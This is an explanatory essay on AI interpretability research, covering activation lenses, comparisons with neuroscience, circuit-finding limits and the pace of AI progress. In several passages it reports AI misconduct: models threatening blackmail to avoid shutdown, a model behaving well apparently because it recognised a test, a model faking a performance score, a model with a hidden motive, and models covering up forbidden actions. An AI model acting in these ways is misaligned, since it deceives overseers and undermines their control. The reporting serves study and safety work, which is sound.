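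These patterns, which Anthropic calls the J-space, make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When researchers deleted the strongest ones throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success on multi-step problems fell almost to zero. Other experiments showed the same division. After researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model identified a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked, it continued the passage in good Spanish. The lens therefore captures an important part of the model's activity but misses most of the rest.

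The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which information becomes conscious when a shared channel broadcasts it to many specialised parts of the brain. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, discuss several close similarities between the brain's workspace and the model's in their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also lists differences. The brain's workspace depends on loops that send signals back, whereas activity in a transformer passes through the layers in one direction. The paper takes no position on whether the model experiences anything.

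The lens works only for concepts that fit into a single token, and its results are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version in *Circuits Updates*. The new version sorts the activity into groups, calculates a separate table for each, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably.

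### What these methods have found

In one test of whether a model will commit blackmail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and finds evidence that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened to reveal the affair, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything. When researchers switched off the patterns related to being in a test, the model threatened blackmail in some runs.

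Nobody had seen Sonnet 4.5 do this, and its ordinary test results would have made people too confident in it. The experiment also answers the doubt about descriptions written by a second copy, because here the patterns changed what the model did. It can't show what Sonnet 4.5 would do in a real office, since a model with some of its activity removed is not quite the model people use. Anthropic cautiously concludes that the model's good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test.

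A training experiment in the full paper tested a prediction more directly. If the model reasons with patterns for text it might produce, changing its response to an interruption should also change its behaviour when nobody interrupts. The researchers trained a model to respond with ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations without interruption, although they had not trained that behaviour. When they removed the new patterns, most of the improvement disappeared.

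To test its language autoencoders, Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a secret motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Without access to the training data, auditors who had the autoencoders worked out the motive 12–15% of the time, compared with under 3% for those who had only other tools. The autoencoders clearly helped, but auditors using them still failed in at least 85% of attempts, even though the model was designed to have one discoverable secret.

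Companies also use these tools on models they are about to release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible. In a task from the same model's pre-release audit, it was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false numbers. Anyone could have caught the cheating by checking the file, so the lens mainly added evidence that it was not accidental.

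### From full explanations to useful tools

Two of the leading teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues announced Google DeepMind's change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, and wanted to judge their progress by experiments. Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of a network's mechanisms, and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

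One of Lindsey's reasons is that AI systems have begun to cause real incidents, including attacks on other people's computers and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led a model to act as it did, and they can't wait for a complete theory. Partial tools might also be enough to meet Amodei's 2027 target of reliably detecting most problems in a model. Other researchers still pursue the older goal of complete explanations, which Barez and colleagues list among six current approaches to the field, along with studying how networks change during training and using AI agents to do the research.

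Lindsey's other main reason is that people may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of a model's reasoning stays in its activations, its developers will have to rely more on tools that read them.

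## Whether artificial networks are easier to understand than brains

In his appeal to neuroscientists at Cosyne 2026, Chris Olah argued, according to ccli, that language models are easier to study than brains. He had given his reasons in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short essay on how much easier his job was than a neuroscientist's. Lillicrap and Kording had allowed that brains might instead prove easier to describe if they are strongly modular. These views are compatible, because a system can be easy to experiment on and still have no simple explanation.

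### Olah's advantages

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network while it processes millions of inputs. The recordings contain no noise, and the same units are available again the next day. The OmniMouse project, by contrast, recorded about 32,000 neurons per mouse, out of roughly 70 million in a mouse's brain. Full access to artificial networks has clearly been useful, since sparse autoencoders and automatic descriptions of units both depend on recordings made while a network processes huge amounts of text.

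Researchers also have every weight in an artificial network and know exactly what each unit does with its inputs. Olah thought people could read a network's algorithms directly off its weights. In 2021 Cammarata and colleagues rebuilt a large part of an image network from scratch, the part that detects curves, and spliced their version into the original, which is one of the most demanding tests of understanding. In large language models, researchers use the weights to run the model and to calculate how a change in one layer affects the next, but they rarely work out an algorithm from them. Even the graphs that Anthropic traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku each describe the model's computation on a single prompt.

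Image networks repeat the same detector across the whole picture, so researchers need to study it only once. Olah put the number of neurons in human V1, the primary visual cortex, at about 150 million, whereas early vision in Google's image network InceptionV1 has about 1,000 distinct units, few enough for people to examine them all. Language models also apply the same weights to every token, but they have far more distinct units. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million in the feed-forward steps of its 96 layers, or 49,152 per layer.

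Another of Olah's advantages is that researchers can generate a picture that strongly activates a unit. They start with random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the unit's activity. If a whole dog's head appears, the unit probably detects heads and not just ears or fur. However, researchers usually add rules that make the picture look more natural, and these can influence what appears. The method is harder to use on language models because words can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can. Goodfire's agents got round this by writing passages that activated chosen neurons. Neuroscientists can design images using an artificial network that stands in for the brain, as Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo did for V4. Olah worries that parts of such an image may affect only the artificial network.

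The most useful advantage of artificial networks has probably been that researchers can alter them precisely. Neuroscientists can use light to switch neurons on or off, but a researcher can set any unit in an artificial network to any value or change a single weight. In 2020 Jacob Hilton and colleagues removed features from a game-playing network so that it could no longer detect one type of enemy but kept its other skills. Nanda's test of the modular addition circuit and Anthropic's replacement of "France" with "China" also depended on this kind of control.

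Olah's last main point was that many researchers can study exactly the same network. He knew some of InceptionV1's units so well that he could recognise by eye which ones a colleague had used to make an image. Neuroscientists soon lose access to the neurons they record, because electrodes come out, animals die and the neurons change.

AI companies replace their models within months. Anthropic listed features in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, traced calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 and studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its new lens in 2026. Researchers can keep old weights indefinitely, but a catalogue of one model's units doesn't automatically apply to the next, whereas biologists can still use the 1986 map of a worm's nervous system. Outsiders also can't inspect the weights of most leading models.

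### Copying, resetting and freezing

A researcher can save a network, test it and then restore the saved copy, so every trial starts from the same state, whereas an animal may remember the last trial. In Burke's experiment on the timing of rewards, a mouse that had learned that the tone predicted sugar water could not learn it again from scratch, so comparing two schedules required two groups of mice. With a network, researchers can train identical copies in different ways and compare the results.

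Another benefit, Hinton said in his Nobel Prize interview, is that developers can freeze a model's weights and measure whether it discriminates, for example in parole decisions, whereas people may behave differently if they realise they are being measured. He called this the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran more cleanly during emissions tests.

Language models have since weakened this argument. Freezing a model stops it from learning during a test, but the model can still recognise a test from the text it receives, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did in the blackmail experiment. Even so, Anthropic's researchers could switch off the patterns related to being in a test and see what the model did without them, which nobody can do to a person.

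### Regions, wiring and evolution

Brains are laid out in broadly the same way in everyone, an advantage missing from Olah's list. The visual cortex is at the back of the head, and the substantia nigra, a small region that supplies much of the brain's dopamine, does similar work in many species. A scientist who finds something in one brain therefore knows roughly where to look in the next. In an ordinary artificial network, nothing ties a function to a particular unit within a layer. If training starts from different random numbers, the same function may appear somewhere else.

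*The case for radical optimism about interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the brain's energy use and sparse connections may make it easier to interpret. Computation spread across the brain uses energy, so evolution would favor keeping related computation close together. Because a neuron has few connections, it would also do better if one of its inputs represented "tree" by itself. A unit in an artificial network that can receive signals from a whole layer can detect "tree" even if the information is spread over hundreds of other units.

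OpenAI's sparse networks support this argument, because their circuits were simpler than those of ordinary networks. Sparse wiring may therefore help explain why parts of a brain are readable. But the sparse networks also needed far more computing power, which makes sparse wiring an inefficient way to make a language model readable.

A map of the brain also makes its layout look more fixed than it is. When people born blind read Braille, parts of their visual cortex become active. After 150 years of research, neuroscientists are still revising what the language region above the left ear does. Even a correct map mainly shows them where to look. The microprocessor also had distinct regions, but averaging activity over them did not reveal how the chip worked.

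What researchers learn about one artificial network can also help them understand another. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah says that different image networks learn many of the same features, with the same connections between them. Researchers may therefore be able to predict which features a new network will contain, though not which units will contain them. Some of these features also appear in brains. In 2005 researchers recorded a cell in a patient's brain that responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. In 2021 OpenAI found units in an image network that responded similarly to other people and characters.

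Biologists can find clues to what a brain region is for by comparing species and asking what problem the region helped their ancestors solve, but they can't replay the evolution of the cortex. Artificial networks have a much better historical record, at least for people inside the company that trained them. Developers know what they rewarded and can save a network at every stage of training. Nanda's team used such saved copies to watch the adding circuit form.

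### Reading brains with electrodes

The LessWrong post also argues that people have been surprisingly good at reading brains. In its thought experiment, researchers study alien AIs with 1960s technology. They can't copy or pause the machines, and they can put at most ten electrodes in each, all much larger than the surrounding circuits. Few people would expect them to find where such a machine registers reward. Yet in 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that rats would seek out electrical stimulation of certain parts of their brains, and ten years later Robert Heath reported similar results in people. The author concludes that brains must be much easier to interpret than the artificial networks of the time.

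The post concedes that the results may be less impressive than they look, and that neuroscientists have put far more effort into brains than anyone has put into networks. It is also unclear exactly what researchers found with the electrodes. The psychologist Kent Berridge has argued that such stimulation may make an animal want something intensely without giving it much pleasure. If so, the term "reward centres" conflates wanting with pleasure, which are separate in the brain.

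The comparison is also out of date. Researchers can now strengthen a feature in a language model so that it keeps mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, and a simple probe can detect harmful requests almost perfectly. The post admires similar achievements in neuroscience. A commenter called such clues "ersatz interpretability", as opposed to "real interpretability", which would explain what a model does, why and how, from top to bottom.

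Brain decoding has become very good without providing that kind of explanation. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported a decoder that used signals from 256 electrodes to turn a paralysed man's attempts to speak into text, with up to 97.5% accuracy and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The decoder learned which patterns of activity went with which sounds, without an account of how the man's brain chose his words. In Thompson's terms, decoding is prediction and stimulation is control, and both can work without an explanation.

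*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, suggests why both methods work better on brains and networks than on the microprocessor. Engineers designed each level of a computer to work independently of the details below it, so a single transistor has no stable relationship to anything in a game. Brains and artificial networks improve through many small changes to parts that already work together, which may tie their internal activity more closely to the world. The essay concludes that neuroscientists can find and adjust meaningful activity in both systems but can't fully explain how either produces its behaviour. That seems right for brains and large language models, though not for the smallest networks.

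### Borrowed methods

Neuroscience and machine learning increasingly use the same methods. In his essay for The Transmitter, Gershman observes that neuroscientists have become more interested in prediction just as machine learning researchers have become more interested in causes. Some of the overlap is shallow, since scientists in almost any field switch something off to see what changes. Sparse autoencoders borrow a more specific idea from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a program to describe photographs using few active elements at a time, and it learned edge detectors like those in V1. Sparse autoencoders describe a network's activity in the same way.

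He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, recommend that AI researchers borrow Marr's levels as well as laboratory methods. To study deception, for instance, they suggest defining what counts as a lie and when the model benefits from telling one before looking for the units involved. They think AI researchers have mostly started with the units. They also point out that neuroscientists have long known of neurons with "mixed selectivity", which respond to combinations of unrelated things. Features packed together are therefore a problem in both fields, though researchers still dispute how common they are in language models.

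### How many experiments it takes to find a circuit

Better tools can't remove every obstacle. In *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, Ramaswamy (2019) imagined a scientist who has an animal's full wiring map and can record, stimulate or silence any of its neurons. Each experiment shows the activity of every neuron and whether the animal still performs a certain behaviour. A group of neurons is sufficient if the animal still performs the behaviour when all the others are silenced. One natural goal is to find the smallest sufficient group.

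A network of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible groups of neurons. For the worm's 302 neurons, that is about 8 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But a huge number of possibilities doesn't always make a search difficult. A navigation program can find the shortest route without trying every one.

Ramaswamy therefore took problems that computer scientists already considered hard and showed how to turn any example of them into a neural circuit, so that finding the right group of neurons would also solve the original problem. If a few experiments were always enough to find that group, a computer could simulate them and quickly solve hundreds of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Most experts believe that no such method exists, an assumption known as P ≠ NP. Ramaswamy concluded that the number of experiments must grow exponentially in the worst case, but P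 ≠ NP rules out only growth as a fixed power of the number of neurons. Showing that the growth is exponential requires a stronger assumption, which many experts also accept. His result applies even to an exact simulation, so it covers artificial networks too.

Time also limits experiments on brains more tightly, because most animals have more neurons than seconds to live. A person has about 86 billion neurons and lives for around 2.5 billion seconds, so a scientist who silenced one neuron a second would need more than 30 lifetimes. Artificial networks don't have this limit. Silencing each of GPT-3's 4.7 million units in turn while it processes a single token would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, which one modern AI chip could in principle do in about half an hour. But this advantage largely disappears for pairs of units, because silencing every pair would take about 4 × 10²⁴ operations,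 more than ten times the computation OpenAI used to train the model.

Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) found that the problem stays hard even when researchers can map, record and intervene without limit. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved similar results for multi-layer perceptrons, networks of simple layers like those in the second step of each transformer layer. They considered many definitions of a circuit and found that many of the searches for circuits are intractable, and that many remain so even when an approximate answer is enough.

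Some easier searches are manageable, such as the search for a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which is sufficient for a behaviour and contains at least one neuron it can't work without. Suppose a behaviour works when eight neurons are all active and fails when none are. A scientist activates only the first four, and the behaviour fails. It works with the first six but fails with the first five. So the first six form a sufficient circuit, and the sixth is essential to it. This took three experiments because each one halved the range. Ramaswamy estimated that about 40 experiments would be enough for a brain of 100 billion neurons. But the search reveals little about the other neurons in the circuit, most of which could be irrelevant.

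The hard circuits in these proofs exist because somebody built a puzzle into them, and training may rarely produce anything like that. For example, researchers found the circuit that handles Mary and John in GPT-2 Small without trying every combination of attention heads. Newer methods are faster. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, turns the search into an optimisation problem, so a program can learn which connections to keep. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method whose running time grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines, which is far slower than exponential growth. Twice as many places would take about four times as long.

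These methods avoid the worst case partly because they don't guarantee finding the smallest circuit. The circuit they find may not be the only one. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that researchers can get several different circuits for the same behaviour, depending on how they do the analysis. Ramaswamy noted that his hard circuits look rather simple, since they just turn a stimulus into a response. Nobody has shown whether the circuits behind a language model's more complicated abilities are closer to the easy cases or the hard ones.

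### Interventions that point to the wrong place

Researchers often conclude that a part is responsible for a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this reasoning with 652 facts that the language model GPT-J could reproduce. To find where a fact is stored, they first disrupted the model's processing of the subject's name. In an example about the Space Needle, this cut the probability of the correct answer, "Seattle", from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original activity in a few layers at a time to see which layers brought the correct answer back.

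Knowing where this procedure locates a fact barely helps predict how well editing a given layer will change it. Hase and colleagues edited the weights in various layers to make the model state something false instead. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the procedure's results raised this only to 94.8%. The procedure could still be right about where a fact is stored, but a successful edit at some layer is not evidence that the fact was there.

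*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) reports an even clearer failure. Earlier researchers had picked 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads that seemed to encode truthfulness. Adjusting them made the model's answers more truthful, while the same simple adjustment to random heads did much less. But when Wang and Veitch trained the adjustment to work as well as possible, 16 random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and almost as well as retraining the whole model. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were good enough on their own. This was one behaviour in one fairly small model, but a trained adjustment can evidently put a behaviour into a place that had no special connection with it.

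A tiny network shows how else an intervention can mislead. It is based on an example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues. Unit A copies the input, but nothing reads it. Unit B affects the output with a weight of 2 but is always zero. Unit C copies the input and feeds the output with a weight of 1, so it does all the work. A researcher runs the network on an input of 1, copies in some activity from a run on an input of 5, and looks at the output:

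| Copied from the other run | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| The average of A and B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| The difference between A and B | 3 | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| All of A and B | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Copying the average of A and B, while keeping the difference between them the same, has the same effect as copying C because it activates B, which plays no part in the network's normal work. The researcher might wrongly conclude that A and B carry the information to the output. Copying all of A and B reveals the mistake, because the output stays at 1.

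In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose this last comparison as a general check. They proved that, for small enough changes, the effects of such separate parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a bigger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the table, copying the average adds 4 to the output and copying the difference subtracts 4, so copying both changes nothing.

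This matters because a popular method uses training to find the part with the desired effect. In one small model reading a film review, changing the part it found moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training goal, from producing the largest possible effect to matching the effect of replacing the whole input. Across 14 models, this removed most of the excess when they tested the activity just before the output, so the extra effect had come mainly from the method. It is less certain whether dormant units like B explain such results in real models, and other researchers dispute the case that Makelov's team described.

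The same errors can occur in brain experiments, such as the one that made rodents freeze. A neuroscientist can compare the effects of different cells, as Shiu's team did in the fly, but can't copy the entire state of a brain region from one moment to another.

### Simplified pictures that fail on new data

Both fields also simplify their data with dimensionality reduction. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, checked whether a simplified network still behaves like the original. They trained small transformers to match brackets of up to 20 types, nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent one still open.

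Friedman and colleagues reduced the queries and keys in one attention layer to four dimensions. On familiar arrangements of brackets, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, the original still did almost perfectly, but the simplified one often made mistakes. Another simplification, which let the network attend to only one earlier bracket at a time, did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting. Anyone relying on these versions would have underestimated the network in the first case and overestimated it in the second. The team also found gaps between simplified and original versions of larger networks trained on Java code when they tested them on other programming languages.

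One cause may be that the biggest patterns in a network's activity are not always the most important ones. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. With only its two largest patterns, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to identify the hard one better than chance.

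Neuroscientists can compare a simplified description of a brain's computation with new recordings, but they can't put it into the animal and see whether the animal still behaves normally. Researchers can routinely run this test on an artificial network, provided they think to try unfamiliar inputs.

### Which differences matter most

| | Artificial networks | Brains |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Every unit, on any number of inputs | A small share of neurons, with noise |
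| Connections | All strengths known | Full maps for a few small animals, with most strengths missing |
| Interventions | Exact, and repeatable on identical copies | Less exact, and may change the animal |
| Layout | Functions can appear in different units after each training run | Broadly the same regions in everyone |
| History | Developers can save every stage of training | Clues from evolution, but no replay |
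| What researchers study | New models within months, often private | Stable species, but individuals differ and die |
| Awareness of tests | Possible, but researchers can suppress some signs of it | Possible in people, with no way to remove it |
| Finding the smallest circuit | Intractable in the worst case | Equally hard, with far fewer experiments available |

The most important advantage of artificial networks is that researchers can make exact changes to identical copies, which lets them find out when an attractive explanation is wrong. They discovered that the edits and simplified networks were misleading by rerunning the same model with a better comparison. Similar mistakes in neuroscience may go unnoticed for years.

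The most useful advantage of studying brains over artificial networks is that brains share a common layout, though this helps researchers find where something happens more than it helps them explain how. The biggest obstacle to understanding either one is how much a large system has learned. Researchers can test a language model millions of times and still have thousands of different procedures to work out.

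Small systems give the fairest comparison. Nanda's team explained nearly all of a network that does addition with almost 250,000 weights, while biologists still can't do the same for a worm with 302 neurons. The worm does much more than add, and its neurons are far more complicated than artificial units, so the two can't be compared by size alone. But the comparison suggests that artificial networks are easier to understand when they do something simple. For the largest models, researchers have shown only that they are easier to investigate.

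## Whether capability will stay ahead of interpretability

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved away from trying to explain whole networks, while the networks keep improving. Together with the history of brain science, this suggests an argument about the future:

1. Engineers built machines that can see, converse and prove theorems before scientists could explain how brains do these things.
2. They got ahead because capability has a score and a market, while explanations have no agreed test and few buyers.
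3. The same causes now slow down attempts to explain the machines.
4. Nothing new is strong enough to outweigh those causes.
5. Capability will therefore keep outrunning interpretability.

The first premise holds, because the people who forecast that brain science would lead were wrong. The other premises are only partly true, and the conclusion is about a different gap from the first premise.

### Two gaps

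The first premise compares machines with what people know about brains, while the conclusion compares machines with what people know about the machines. Either gap could close while the other stayed open. If AI tools helped biologists explain the worm's nervous system, people would know more about brains but no more about the tools. Conversely, a full account of how Claude adds two numbers would not explain how a child does it.

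Brain science also lagged because brains are very hard to record and alter, a reason missing from the second premise. Artificial networks are much easier to experiment on, so the history of neuroscience probably makes interpretability look harder than it is.

On the other hand, brains stay much the same while scientists study them, whereas every advance in capability creates something new to explain. Engineers eventually explained steam engines and aeroplanes, but in each case one theory covered all the later models. Nobody can explain a network before somebody trains it, so interpretability will nearly always come after capability. If the conclusion means only this, it is true but less important than whether the unexplained part of the best models grows or shrinks, especially the part that could do harm.

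### Scores, buyers and a moving target

There is now some commercial demand for explanations. Amodei points out that the law requires lenders to explain some mortgage decisions, which keeps them from using models whose decisions they can't explain. He wrote that Anthropic would try to make money from interpretability and urged competitors to invest in it to avoid being left behind. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire, an interpretability company, about an acquisition or partnership. This demand is tiny compared with the demand for capable models, but the second premise is less true than it was in 2012.

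The lack of an agreed test for interpretability is a harder problem. Progress in capability is less open to dispute because language models can be scored on the same mathematics exam. Sparse autoencoders produced features that people found easy to interpret, but a simple probe was better at detecting harmful requests. The autoencoders could be called a success if the goal is readable parts, or a failure if the goal is a working detector.

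The models also keep changing. Anthropic's researchers studied three models in three years, and each time they had to find out again which parts did what. If progress speeds up, they will have less time to study each model before the next one replaces it.

### A model of the two rates

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the rates of progress. Suppose researchers have explained 3% of a leading model's features, which is the most that Amodei's figures for Claude 3 Sonnet allow. If explained features double every a years and total features double every b years, then after t years:

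share explained = 3% × 2^(t/a − t/b)

The table compares two invented cases. In the optimistic one, explained features double every six months and total features every year. In the pessimistic one, explained features double every year and total features every nine months.

| Years from now | Optimistic case | Pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 1 | 6% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 24% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 96% | 0.9% |

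In the optimistic case, the share of features that researchers can explain doubles every year and reaches 100% in just over five years. In the pessimistic case, the share halves every three years, even though researchers explain eight times as many features by the end of that time.

Researchers could find it hard to tell which case they are in. If the model starts with a billion features, the number of unexplained features in the optimistic case grows from 970 million to about 6 billion after three years and 8 billion after four. It then falls to about 1.3 billion after five years and reaches zero a few weeks later. After three years, a researcher would see a backlog six times as large as at the start and might reasonably think interpretability was falling behind.

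The starting share matters less than the rates. If researchers had explained only 0.3% of features, the optimistic case would take a little over eight years instead of five.

Real progress has been much less steady. Anthropic extracted just over 4,000 features from a small transformer in 2023 and more than 30 million from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, an increase of about 13 doublings. The jump came from using a much larger autoencoder on a much larger model. Five more doublings at that pace would have covered a billion features within months, but the field then turned to other methods.

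### Why counting features does not measure understanding

Even a complete list of features would not explain how they work together. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) points out that when a network packs many features into few units, the connections between features get tangled too.

In the earlier example of three features sharing two units, the reading for C is −0.5 whenever only A is present. The weights therefore make A appear to suppress C, but if A and C never occur in the same text, this connection does nothing useful and is only a side effect of the packing. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many connections that went unused across millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues therefore score each connection in a one-layer transformer by how strongly it affects the output and whether it helps, hoping to remove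 the useless ones.

There are also far more connections than features. Thirty million features can form about 450 trillion pairs, and doubling the number of features quadruples the pairs. Researchers could therefore identify every feature and still know very little about how the features interact.

Counting features can also make the task look harder than it is, because some features matter much more than others. Anthropic has found one for genres of music that express discontent, which a safety team probably doesn't need to understand. Understanding 3% of features might be enough if that included the few thousand involved in deception.

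### How fast capability is moving

The best evidence on the pace of capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

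The published estimate uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because the index understated the capability of Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than others do.

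METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace hasn't changed apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included, and researchers outside the company can't study those.

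Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. METR considered it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this risk. Early in November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might soon meet the threshold for accelerated progress. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based more on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress than on what it had observed from current models.

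### From faster models to faster researchers

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress requires speeding up researchers much more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training computation. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total to four while computation still contributes one requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for other assumptions.

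Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a standard economic formula makes progress proportional to the square root of their product:

progress ∝ √(labour × computing power)

With the same computing power, tripling progress takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

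The figure of ten is a guess that depends on several other guesses. A more direct measurement is the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merge each day, which in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the average for 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also at METR, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

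If the number of features grew twice as fast as in the optimistic case above, it and the number of explained features would both double every six months, and the share explained would stay at 3% indefinitely. If AI also doubled the pace of interpretability, researchers would explain all the features in two and a half years. The outcome therefore depends on how much AI speeds up interpretability research compared with capability research.

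Cotra's formula gives some reason to think interpretability could gain more. Amodei writes that academics can do many parts of it without huge computing resources, so it may depend more on labour. In the formula, a tenfold increase in labour speeds up a field about 3.2 times if it relies equally on labour and computing power, and ten times if it relies only on labour. But this argument assumes that AI systems are as good at interpretability research as at improving benchmark scores.

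### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested how well AI agents could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours. Each agent would propose a training method, spend about half an hour training a model with it, receive a score and share the result with the others.

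In Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents' best methods reduced all ten alignment failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For deception, they closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for human ideas. Experienced researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and on those the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

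The contest favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The check for side effects was also loose. On a test of following instructions, the winning methods scored lower than the original model for all ten failures, though each drop was small enough to be due to chance.

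In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit. The released model, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. So an AI system can do much of this work on a slightly stronger model when a program does the scoring.

None of this work is interpretability, because the agents changed how models behaved and could raise a score without learning anything about what went on inside the model. Chen and colleagues warn that even this kind of work may fall behind capability. Harder failures may appear only when a model works for days on a task, so each attempt to fix one would take much longer than half an hour, while feedback on capability would remain easier to get.

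Some interpretability research can also be scored. For instance, a program could check how well Goodfire's descriptions of neurons predicted their activity. AI systems will probably speed up this kind of work a great deal, but deciding which questions are worth asking is harder to score.

### Judging which research is worth doing

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this sort of judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments, and experienced researchers rated them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Models then predicted which of two proposals the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

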